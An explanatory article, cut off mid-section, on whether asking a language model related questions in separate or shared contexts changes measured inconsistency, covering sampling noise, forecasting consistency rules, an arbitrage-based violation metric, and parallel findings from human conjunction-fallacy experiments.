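# Asking related questions in separate contexts or in the same context when testing language models for inconsistency

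## What a context is, and the two ways to ask related questions

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, using numerical parameters (its "weights") that the developer set by training it on a very large body of writing. Researchers often test whether a model's answers are consistent by asking it two logically related questions and comparing the replies. For example, suppose X is a candidate in an election that somebody will win. The correct answer to exactly one of the questions "Will X win the election?" and "Will someone other than X win?" is yes. If the model answers with probabilities, the two should sum to 1.

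The tester does not need to know who will win to use such tests. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. If the model puts Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage below 50%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. The paper applies the same reasoning to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program stronger than any human player. In some positions, rotating or mirroring the board, which cannot affect the outcome, changed the program's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%. Consistent forecasts can still be wrong. A model that gives X a 90% chance of winning and all the other candidates together 10% is coherent, even if X is a hopeless candidate.

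The tester must also decide whether to ask the two questions in separate conversations, with nothing from one included in the other, or in the same conversation. This choice often changes the conclusion about whether the model is consistent. Psychologists faced a similar difficulty with human subjects decades ago.

### Context and fresh context

A model's context is everything it can read when it produces an answer, including instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, retrieved text and stored memory. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, compares the context to working memory and distinguishes it from training data. The context also includes the answer so far, so a model reads the first half of its reply while it writes the second.

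What a model learned in training is stored in its weights and is available in every conversation, but the content of other conversations is not. Software usually reaches a model through a programming interface (API). Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes its interface as stateless by default, which means that the software must send the whole history again with each new message to continue a conversation. A chatbot seems to remember earlier messages in a chat because the software re-sends them. If a tester sends only "Will someone other than X win?", the model has no record that it answered the question about X a second earlier. This is a fresh context, meaning one that contains none of the test's other questions or their answers. The tester also controls the history, and can leave out an earlier answer or insert one that the model never gave.

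Opening a new chat window does not guarantee a fresh context, because some products store memories across chats. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a reporting checklist, which warns that earlier conversations can affect new ones unless the user disables this memory. Every API call in the study was independent, and in a separate condition the prompt included each simulated participant's previous trials.

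### Why the same question can get different answers

At each step, a model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. If "Yes" has probability 0.7 and "No" has probability 0.3 after the question "Will X win the election?", about seven in ten fresh contexts will produce a yes, and any two of them will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though the model is the same.

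The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Answers often vary even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token and should in theory repeat the same answer exactly. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to other users' requests to the same server. The server handles requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

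Before calling a difference between answers a contradiction, a tester needs to know the noise floor, which is how much answers differ when the identical question is asked again in a fresh context. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature 0 gave a distinct text in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b, two small models. At temperature 0.7, almost every run was different. These figures overstate how often the answers disagree, because two different texts may give the same yes or no. But scores also vary. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which covers tests where models carry out tasks over many steps, the best and worst runs under identical settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration.

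### The two designs and the range between them

In a separate-context design, the tester asks each related question in a fresh context. In a same-context design, the tester asks the questions in one prompt or in successive turns, so the model can see the other questions. Some researchers call these between-context and within-context designs. Intermediate designs are also possible.

A joint prompt puts both election questions in a single message, so the model can read the second question before it answers the first. Sequential questioning asks one question per turn. The model answers "Will X win the election?" before it sees the other question, then answers "Will someone other than X win?" with the first question and its own reply in view. If the instructions are the same, the first answer is therefore equivalent to one from a fresh context, and only the second answer can be affected by the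 shared context.

Further along, the tester might ask about X, spend a dozen turns on travel plans, and only then ask about the other candidates. Memory experiments use this arrangement. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), for instance, put 1, 3, 7 or 15 other trials between successive presentations of the same word. Adding turns between questions is a poor substitute for a fresh context because, unlike a person, the model normally has its earlier answer available word for word in the context. That answer's influence may still weaken, since Anthropic notes that accuracy and recall decline as a context gets longer, and some software drops the oldest turns or replaces them with a summary. A tester who uses long conversations should find out which of these has happened. Separate contexts, at the far end of the range, make this check unnecessary.

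Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) built *QSTN*, a software tool for giving questionnaires to models in three of these arrangements: all the questions in one prompt, one question per turn, and one question per new context. They had ten models play 7,530 respondents to an American election survey and rate their feelings towards various groups from 0 to 100. For Llama-3.3-70B, the joint prompt brought the spread of answers within each subpopulation about 8% closer to the real spread than separate contexts did, but accuracy for individual respondents hardly changed. Among smaller models, the best arrangement varied. Asking one simulated respondent sixteen questions took 723 input tokens in a joint prompt, 4,288 in separate contexts and 8,216 in successive turns, where the software re-sends the growing history each time.

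*SCBO* (2026) reports that surveys of simulated respondents usually ask one question per prompt. Whether the choice matters depends on the task. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), models scored a business venture on ten criteria, either in ten separate prompts or in one form with ten fields, and many of the scores differed significantly between the two. The experiment used only one venture description, so it shows that scores can shift but gives little evidence of how often they do. In *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), a study of mental imagery tasks, OpenAI's o3 scored an average of 3.18 with all the items in one context and 3.11 with a new context for each, a difference that was not significant.

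### Between-subjects and within-subjects experiments on people

Psychologists and economists face a similar choice. In a between-subjects experiment, one group of people would answer "Will X win the election?" and another group would answer "Will someone other than X win?" In a within-subjects experiment, the same people would answer both. Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, describe the two designs as "two endpoints on a single continuum". The continuum runs from asking both questions on one page, to asking them on separate pages, to asking them in sessions days or months apart.

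Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn (2012), in *Experimental methods*, reviewed comparisons of within-subjects and between-subjects designs and found that the results sometimes agree and sometimes do not. Lambdin and Shaffer gave 89 students both versions of three classic problems in random order. They analysed all the answers, then repeated the analysis with only each student's first answer, which makes the comparison between-subjects, and reached the same conclusions. Lambdin and Shaffer also cite cases where the design reverses the finding. People's probability judgements ignore the background rate of an event when each person sees only one rate, but respond strongly to it when each person sees several.

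Asking people both questions risks carry-over, which is any effect of an earlier question or answer on a later answer. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, treated practice and heightened attention to the differences between conditions as separate problems. He also argued that the between-subjects design is not a neutral standard, because a single condition supplies its own context. Lambdin and Shaffer recount a later demonstration by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, in which people who rated only the number 9 judged it larger than a separate group judged 221. Presumably 9 brings single digits to mind, and 221 brings other three-digit numbers. Likewise, a fresh context removes the other question for a language model, but the model still answers in light of whatever the remaining question and instructions suggest.

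### A person asked twice and a model run twice

A person cannot answer both election questions at the same moment, or answer the second as if the first had never come up. List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, explains what this means for experiments in general. Within-subjects data show how each individual's two outcomes are related, but a clean estimate requires that the effect of the first condition not persist into the second. Between-subjects data avoid this requirement but give only the separate distributions for the two groups.

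Asking each question to a different group loses considerable information for anyone studying contradiction. Suppose one random group gives X an average chance of 0.60, and another gives "someone other than X" an average of 0.55. The averages sum to 1.15, so some people must hold views that do not fit together, but nobody can tell which people or how many. Even averages of 0.60 and 0.40, which sum to 1, can hide incoherence. Half the population might answer 0.8 and 0.6, and the other half 0.4 and 0.2. Every person would then be incoherent, and nobody could tell from the averages. Asking the same people both questions weeks apart helps, but as Greenwald points out, only to the extent that the effect of the first question wears off.

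Testing a model avoids this dilemma. The tester can ask "Will X win the election?" in one fresh context and "Will someone other than X win?" in another. The same weights produce both answers, and neither answer can affect the other. Duan, Li and Cai (2024), in *MacBehaviour*, a software package for running psychological experiments on models, compare the one-trial-per-conversation design to a participant who comes in for just one trial. With a model, though, each new participant is the same individual with no memory of earlier trials. A separate-context test therefore avoids carry-over, like a between-subjects experiment, but still compares answers from a single respondent.

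The difference between the designs can be written down. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two questions and y₁ and y₂ the answers, with the instructions held fixed. The probability of a given pair of answers is

- in separate contexts: p(y₁ | x₁) × p(y₂ | x₂)
- in successive turns: p(y₁ | x₁) × p(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂)
- in a joint prompt: p(y₁ | x₁, x₂) × p(y₂ | x₁, x₂, y₁)

where the bar means "given". With separate contexts, each answer depends on its own question alone. In successive turns, the second answer also depends on the first question and the first answer. In a joint prompt, even the first answer depends on both questions.

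Researchers disagree about whether repeated runs of one model count as separate subjects. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), a work on legal judgements, treats thousands of sessions as independent experimental subjects because no session has access to another's output. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) contains the objection that these runs share the same parameters and training history, so counting them as separate participants exaggerates the sample size. The objection is sound when the goal is to generalise to a population, because a thousand runs describe one model precisely but provide no information about a second. A test for contradiction, however, needs the runs to share weights, because it compares answers from the same model.

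When a tester asks related questions in separate contexts, each context needs the same instructions. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) points out that people keep their experiences and political identities when nobody mentions them, while a model session gets such an identity only from the prompt. If the tester has the model play a particular voter in the first context but omits the description from the second, the model answers as two different characters.

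### Four things that testers call inconsistency

| What varies | What the tester compares | Election example |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | The identical question, repeated in fresh contexts | "Will X win the election?" gets yes, then no |
| Sensitivity to wording | Two phrasings with the same meaning | "Will X win the election?" gets 0.60; "Is X going to be elected?" gets 0.50 |
| Incoherence between related answers | Answers that together break a rule of logic or probability | X gets 0.60; "someone other than X" gets 0.55 |
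| Contradiction inside one conversation | Two answers in the same context, the earlier one still in view | The model predicts that X will win, and ten turns later that X will lose |

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe sensitivity to wording as a failure of invariance, meaning that the output changes when the input is changed in a way that should make no difference. In one of their examples, a model's answer shifts towards an opinion the user has mentioned. With related questions, a change to the input should instead produce a matching change in the output. If a model gives a probability of p for "Will X win the election?", it should give 1 − p for "Will someone other than X win?"

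Random variation can easily look like incoherence. Suppose a model says yes to "Will X win the election?" with probability 0.7 and yes to "Will someone other than X win?" with probability 0.3. These probabilities are consistent because they add up to 1. But if the tester samples one answer to each question in separate contexts, 42% of the pairs will be contradictory, with both answers yes in 21% and both no in 21%. Fluri and colleagues recognise that randomness can make a model break a consistency rule in this way, and they suggest averaging over several outputs. They add that a model which often contradicts itself through randomness alone is still unfit for high-stakes use. This is a fair point, since most users see only one answer.

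Changing a prompt's wording can make answers vary more than randomness alone does. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, altering the input at temperature 0 raised the share of distinct texts from 24% to 57% for gpt-4o-mini and from 9% to 27% for llama3.1-8b. A tester who gets inconsistent answers to the two election questions should therefore check whether simply rewording one of them causes as much inconsistency.

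*Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of incoherence across contexts. The test used number sequences with more than one valid continuation. For example, 7, 11, 15 can continue with 15 or 19, depending on the rule. Models were asked for the next number in one context and for the rule in another. The two answers matched 67% of the time for text-davinci-003 and 82% for GPT-4, both long since superseded. Choosing among valid answers at random would have produced matches 9% and 15% of the time, respectively. Temperature was 0, so sampling explains little of the remaining mismatch.

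A contradiction within one conversation differs from one across separate contexts because the model could read its earlier answer. The model may have made poor use of a long context. The contradiction may also not be a failure. If the user supplied a new poll between the two questions, a model that first favoured X has good reason to change its forecast.

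## Measuring contradictions between answers given in separate contexts

To test for contradictions across separate contexts, a tester writes a base question, derives related questions from it, and checks that the logical relation between them holds. The tester then puts each question to the model in a fresh context and scores the answers as a set. This approach resembles metamorphic testing, in which software engineers run a program on several related inputs and check that the outputs are related as expected. Fluri and colleagues applied the approach to language model forecasts in 2023. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) automated the process and added a common scale for scoring answers against ten logical rules.

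### Writing and checking the questions

Paleka and colleagues took base questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold and from news articles, then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, derive related questions. GPT-4o wrote a negation of each base question. From pairs of base questions, it wrote a question about both events and a conditional question about one event, assuming the other happens. Some combinations make little sense, such as SpaceX's future value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest, so a model rated 2,000 combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the best 200 for each rule.

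The table lists the four rules testers use most. F is the probability given in the model's answer, P is "X wins the election", and Q is "X's party wins a majority in parliament".

| Rule | What the answers must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | If X has 0.62, "someone other than X wins" must have 0.38 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, F(A) ≤ F(B) | "X wins by at least 5 points" cannot exceed "X wins" |
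| Conjunction | F(P and Q) is at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 (and at least 0), and at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q) | With 0.62 for P and 0.70 for Q, "both" must lie between 0.32 and 0.62 |
| Conditional probability | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | With 0.62 for P and 0.80 for Q if X wins, "both" must have about 0.50 |

The logical relation between questions has to hold under their exact terms. Suppose a model is asked "Will X win by December?" and "Will someone other than X win by December?" If the election might be postponed, it's possible that neither event happens, so the model can answer 0.5 and 0.3 without contradicting itself. Paleka and colleagues used another model call to reject question sets with such faults. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, measured how well this kind of screening works. Their AI judge approved 1,580 of 1,581 negations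 but only 369 of 404 partitions, which are sets of outcomes where exactly one must occur. The researchers then read 50 approved sets of each type and found no errors, which puts the error rate among approved sets of each type below about 6% with 95% confidence.

The wording of a negation can also push the model towards one answer. Someone who asks "Is it not correct that X will win?" seems to expect a yes. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes this pull towards agreement and pairs "Is it true that" with "Is it false that" to keep the two forms symmetrical. Fluri and colleagues caution that test questions written by the tested model may suit it unusually well, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

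The tester must also decide how to obtain a probability. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weights model, 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. When they read the probabilities from the model's first output token, the sum for each pair differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs. When they had the model write the probabilities as numbers, the average difference was 0.122, and the errors leaned towards accepting both. Part of an apparent contradiction in the model's judgement can therefore come from how the tester obtains the probabilities.

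### The arbitrage metric

The simplest score for a negation pair is how far the sum of its two probabilities is from 1. Fluri and colleagues used this score and called a violation strong if it exceeded 0.2. Paleka and colleagues object that it treats very different mistakes alike. For example, giving a statement and its negation probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 scores 0.10, and so does giving them 0.89 and 0.01. But a model that gives the statement 0.89 should give its negation 0.11, eleven times the 0.01 it gave.

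Their alternative treats the model's probabilities as prices in a betting market. If the prices are inconsistent, a trader can place bets that make money whatever happens. (Andrews and Sarkar also apply this betting argument to models' stated forecasts, in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, 2026.) Against a bookmaker who never changed the prices, the trader could win without limit, so the metric assumes a market maker whose prices move as the trader bets. A trader who moves the price of an event from a to b receives ln(b/a) if the event happens and ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) if it does not. The violation V is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. For a negation pair it is

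V = −2 ln( √[F(P) × (1 − F(not P))] + √[(1 − F(P)) × F(not P)] )

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.62 to "X wins" and, in another context, 0.50 to "someone other than X wins". The first square root is √(0.62 × 0.50) = 0.5568 and the second is √(0.38 × 0.50) = 0.4359. They sum to 0.9927, and −2 ln(0.9927) is about 0.015.

The trader earns this by moving the two prices to 0.561 and 0.439, which sum to 1. If X wins, the trader loses 0.100 on the first market and gains 0.115 on the second. If X loses, the trader gains 0.145 on the first and loses 0.130 on the second. The profit is about 0.015 either way.

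Paleka and colleagues count a set as a failure if V is at least 0.01, so this pair fails. They chose the threshold to match the score of a forecaster who gives two rival parties 50% and 60% chances of winning. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 scores 0.057, nearly six times the score of the pair 0.50 and 0.60. Because violating any rule produces a profit in the same unit, the tester can add up violations of different rules.

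### Which rules models break

Failure rates depend heavily on the rule being tested. In Fluri and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9% of negation pairs and 16.0% of questions about quantities that can only move one way over time, such as sporting records. The rate was 58.8% for Bayes' rule, which relates the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A. GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model, failed some negation pairs because it overlooked the word "not", or reasoned correctly and then reported the probability of the opposite event.

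Newer models have improved on some rules more than others. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its complement summed to almost exactly 1. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. But its estimates moved the wrong way on 29.2% of another set of items as the "dose" in the question changed.

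*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses logic questions with known answers instead of forecasts. It has 350 question families, each with a base question and four reformulations. One reformulation is the contrapositive, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Others add a double negation or switch to the passive voice, which should change only the wording. The table shows some of the results from April 2026, without the optional high-reasoning setting for the GPT-5.4 models.

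| Model | Base question correct | All five correct | Base and contrapositive correct | Base and passive voice correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The prompt tells the model to answer "the question" with yes, no or "Cannot be determined", which suggests one question per context. Gu and Chen do not say explicitly that each reformulation had its own context, so citing the study as a separate-context result relies on that inference.

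"All five correct" is also stricter than consistency, because a model that gave the same wrong answer five times would fail. Independent errors would lower the score too. If GPT-5.4 had a 98.9% chance of answering each version correctly, it would get all five right in 94.6% of families (0.989⁵). The observed 86.6% is well below that, so the reformulations must cause some of the errors.

GPT-5.4's high-reasoning setting raised its score on families with stacked negations from 50% to 94%, but lowered its score on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%. The drop came from caution, as the model wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of those 250 questions. Most of the resulting failures were still real contradictions. Only five of the 119 answers can have been to contrapositives, so at most five of the 40 failed families can have received the same wrong answer throughout.

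### The noise floor and paraphrase controls

A fixed threshold such as 0.01 doesn't account for how much a particular model's answers vary by chance. Paleka and colleagues offer a second metric, based on a statistical test, but they also assume its noise level instead of measuring it for the model. Repeating identical questions measures this noise directly. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo the same question four times, the answers differed by more than 0.2 in 6% of cases, compared with about 30% when they used four paraphrases.

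Li and colleagues give a formula for the noise floor of a negation pair. The tester asks both questions twice, each time in a fresh context, and calculates

|(F₁(P) − F₂(P)) + (F₁(not P) − F₂(not P))| / √2

where the subscripts mark the first and second round. The average over many pairs is roughly the violation that a perfectly coherent model with the same random variation would show. The division by √2 is there because the difference between two rounds contains the noise of both. Suppose the election questions get 0.62 and 0.50 in the first round and 0.60 and 0.49 in the second. The pair contributes (0.02 + 0.01)/√2, or about 0.02, to the floor, while its distance from a sum of 1 in the first round is 0.12.

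Li and colleagues mainly tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation should sum to 1. The sums were off by 0.064 on average, about five times Jev's noise floor of 0.013, so chance variation explains little of its incoherence.

In other models, random variation explains many of the contradictions. Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, with web search, each forecasting question independently, and compared a single run with the average of ten. Averaging cut the squared error by 76% on negation pairs but by only 21% on partitions. If the runs were independent, averaging ten of them should remove 90% of the squared error caused by random variation. On that assumption, random variation accounted for about 85% of the negation error but less than a quarter of the partition error, which was mostly systematic. A tester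 therefore needs a separate noise floor for each rule.

Negating a question changes its wording as well as its logic, so the tester needs a paraphrase control, a reworded question with the same meaning. Li and colleagues cite an independent audit, published as a code repository, in which Jev's negation violations on a topic-classification task were no larger than its violations from rewording. Their own experiment has no paraphrase control, but it includes two descriptions of the same event: "the label is not A" and "the label is either B or C", where A, B and C are the only options. Jev's answers for the two descriptions differed by 0.060, almost as much as its average negation violation.

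In Paleka and colleagues' results, OpenAI's o1-mini also failed negation and paraphrase checks at similar rates, 58% and 56%, on the market questions. The gap was wider for GPT-4o-mini on news questions, where it failed 43% of negation checks and 27% of paraphrase checks. Gu and Chen conclude from their data that logical changes, not surface changes, cause inconsistency. Their figures support this for GPT-5.4-mini, which handled the passive voice far better than the contrapositive, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did slightly worse on the passive voice. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 do not clearly support it. Negation failures are evidence of faulty logic only to the extent that they occur more often than failures caused by rewording alone in the same model.

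### Consistency and accuracy

A tester can score consistency immediately but can't check a forecast until the outcome is known. Paleka and colleagues therefore examined whether consistency predicts accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Across forecasters, violations of the conditional probability rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on news questions. Violations of the negation rule correlated with it at 0.60 on market questions but −0.36 on news questions, where forecasters with fewer violations tended to be slightly less accurate.

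The rules might differ in this way because a model can satisfy some of them by answering 0.5 to every question. Such answers give no information about the world, but they satisfy the negation, consequence and conjunction rules. They fail the conditional probability rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

The correlations were calculated from no more than fifteen combinations of model and prompt, many of which share a model. Paleka and colleagues also attribute part of the relationship to better models doing better at both tasks. A model's error rate on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38.

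If consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster more consistent might improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a system that asks GPT-4o-mini a question and its negation, calculates the consistent prices a trader would set, and returns the corrected price as its forecast. After four rounds of correction, negation failures on news questions fell from 43% to 9%, but conjunction failures rose from 20% to 65% and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. The correction makes each forecast consistent only with the forecast for its negation, so the forecasts for "P" and "P and Q" can still become inconsistent with each other. Versions built on other rules worsened the results less, and some became slightly more accurate, but improving consistency on one rule did not reliably improve it on the others.

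Yuan and colleagues explain why removing a contradiction does not necessarily make forecasts more accurate. Suppose a model gives X a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. Changing both to 0.45 removes the contradiction, but makes the first forecast worse if 0.40 was right. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to read the reasoning behind each forecast before reconciling the set, which cut squared negation error by 89% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. When they removed the penalty for inconsistency from the training, the Brier score still improved by 9.7% but consistency improved far less, so the extra accuracy evidently did not come from consistency itself.

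### What spoils a fresh context

All these measurements assume that no information passes from one question to another. A chat product's memory feature can break this assumption, and a tester can check for that by stating an invented fact in one context and asking about it in another. Shared files can also carry information between questions when the model works as an agent. If the model saves notes about X's chances in a project folder, it can open them when it answers the question about the other candidates. Each question therefore needs its own clean copy of the folder.

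Retrieval, where software adds search results or documents to the context, can distort the measurement in two ways. A retrieved page may contain one of the other questions, or an answer to it. The searches may also return different evidence. Yuan and colleagues' forecaster ran its own web search for every question, with prediction-market sites and later news blocked. If one search found an encouraging poll for X and the other found a discouraging one, the two forecasts could conflict even if each was reasonable given its sources. Such a conflict is a fault in the system as a whole, but it shows little about how well the model understands probability. To test the model alone, the tester should supply the same documents in every context.

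The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the question, can reveal the test even when related questions are asked in separate contexts. Fluri and colleagues used a system prompt to tell GPT-4 that it was taking a test of consistency under negation. The prompt also instructed it to work out the opposite question first and included a worked example, which led the model to reconstruct the second question of each pair without seeing it. Strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule.

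Some overlap is unavoidable, because a question about whether X will win and X's party will gain a majority must mention both events. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write each combined question as a natural question that included all the details the forecaster needed. They decided against joining the original questions with a logical operator, partly because such an unnatural format might change how a model behaves.

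### Knowing a rule without applying it

A model that answers related questions in separate contexts can't see one question while answering the other. If it gives probabilities of 0.62 to "X wins" and 0.50 to "someone other than X wins", it may not know that the two must sum to 1. Or it may know the rule but have had no reason to apply it, or it may have interpreted one of the questions differently when it appeared alone. The test gives the same score in all three cases.

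In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1 could satisfy consistency rules when the prompt stated them, but did not reliably apply them otherwise. When it answered related questions separately, its forecasts had a squared negation error of 0.047, equivalent to the probabilities of an event and its negation missing a sum of 1 by about 0.22. The researchers then gave the model each set of related questions, its earlier forecasts and an explicit list of the rules to enforce, and asked for revised forecasts. Every violation disappeared, although the Brier score became 4% worse. In another condition, GPT-5.1 saw the related questions with the earlier forecasts and reasoning, but revised one forecast at a time. Violations of the negation and partition rules then fell by only 18%.

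## Why answers agree more when related questions are asked together

People can also know a rule of probability without applying it. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether people follow such rules more often when they see related questions side by side. Sometimes they do, but a famous experiment about a woman called Linda suggests that seeing both questions is not enough to make people apply the rule.

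### The Linda problem

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda as an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Participants ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One statement was that Linda was a bank teller, and another was that she was a bank teller and an active feminist. The longer statement cannot be more probable than the shorter one, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ranking the longer statement higher is a mistake called the conjunction fallacy.

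In the direct form of Tversky and Kahneman's test, each participant ranked both statements, and 89% of 88 undergraduates ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable than the bank teller. In the indirect form, two groups ranked lists that each contained only one of the two statements. The average ranks were the same in both forms, 3.3 for the feminist bank teller and 4.4 for the bank teller, where 1 is the most probable.

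Participants might have overlooked the relation between two statements in a long list, so Tversky and Kahneman gave 142 students only the two statements and asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Of these students, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman also showed 58 people an argument for each answer. One was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the other was that Linda resembles an active feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The argument from resemblance was preferred by 65%. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people judge such probabilities by how closely Linda matches the typical member of each category, a shortcut they called the representativeness heuristic. Seeing both statements gives people a chance to notice that a feminist bank teller can't be more probable than a bank teller, but many still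 answer by resemblance.

### The dispute over frequencies

Asking for numbers of people instead of percentages made a larger difference. In the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. About 65% of participants gave the second group the higher figure. When Tversky and Kahneman instead asked "how many of the 100 men" were in each group, only 25% did.

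*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's proposal that stating problems as frequencies can reduce or even eliminate many errors of judgement. He and Ralph Hertwig asked people how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers and active in the feminist movement. When the same people answered both questions, the conjunction fallacy disappeared.

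Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that much of the improvement came from the within-subjects design, in which each person answers both questions. Someone who sees both questions can picture the feminist bank tellers as a smaller group inside the larger group of bank tellers. They tested this with three groups of students. The first group estimated both numbers, and most of its answers obeyed the rule. The other two groups estimated one number each, and the average for "bank tellers and active feminists" was significantly higher than the average for "bank tellers". Kahneman and Tversky concluded that a within-subjects design can cue the rule and that frequencies make the cue easier to notice. Lambdin and Shaffer later questioned the claim that the design cues the rule.

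Hertwig suggested instead that participants in the separate groups may have read "bank tellers and active feminists" as everyone in either category, just as "We invited friends and colleagues" means that everyone in both groups was invited. If so, they were right to give a higher number. Hertwig asked groups of 30 students in Munich about 1,000 women like Linda. The average estimates were 132 for "bank tellers", 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", a phrase that is hard to misread.

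Kahneman and Hertwig then designed three experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Each participant estimated either how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers or how many fitted one version of the combined description, but not both. The experiments differed in their filler items, which were other categories on the same page, such as high school teachers. Twenty years later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment without fillers on 1,032 people. The table gives the average estimates.

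| Experiment | Filler items | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, 1 | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, 2 | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, 3 | Five, ranked before estimating | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Hertwig expected the phrase "and are" to remove the ambiguity and therefore the fallacy, which it did in the second experiment but not in the first or third. Kahneman suggested that fillers encourage people to compare categories by resemblance, while a single question encourages close reading. Hertwig pointed out that the five fillers had lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 but left the "and are" estimate almost unchanged. On either account, the result depended on fillers that have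 no bearing on the conjunction rule. A tester who asks a model related questions in separate contexts should therefore keep any other questions identical across those contexts, or leave them out.

The replication went against Hertwig's explanation, because even without fillers the "and are" estimate was twice the estimate for bank tellers. The effect did not appear for a second character, a bohemian dropout called James. Participants estimated 18.4 Republicans and only about 15 Republicans who were also artists, so their averages were consistent with the rule. Nobody in the replication saw both questions, so it confirms that separate groups can give incoherent answers, but the evidence that seeing both questions helps still comes from the earlier studies.

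### Fourteen forecasts in one prompt

Language models show a similar benefit when related questions appear together. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return. The experiment covered 100 combinations of stock and date. They divided possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at minus one, zero and plus one standard deviation. These ranges combine into 14 events, such as "the return falls in the lowest range" and "the return does not fall in the lowest range". In the baseline condition, the models answered each question in a separate session.

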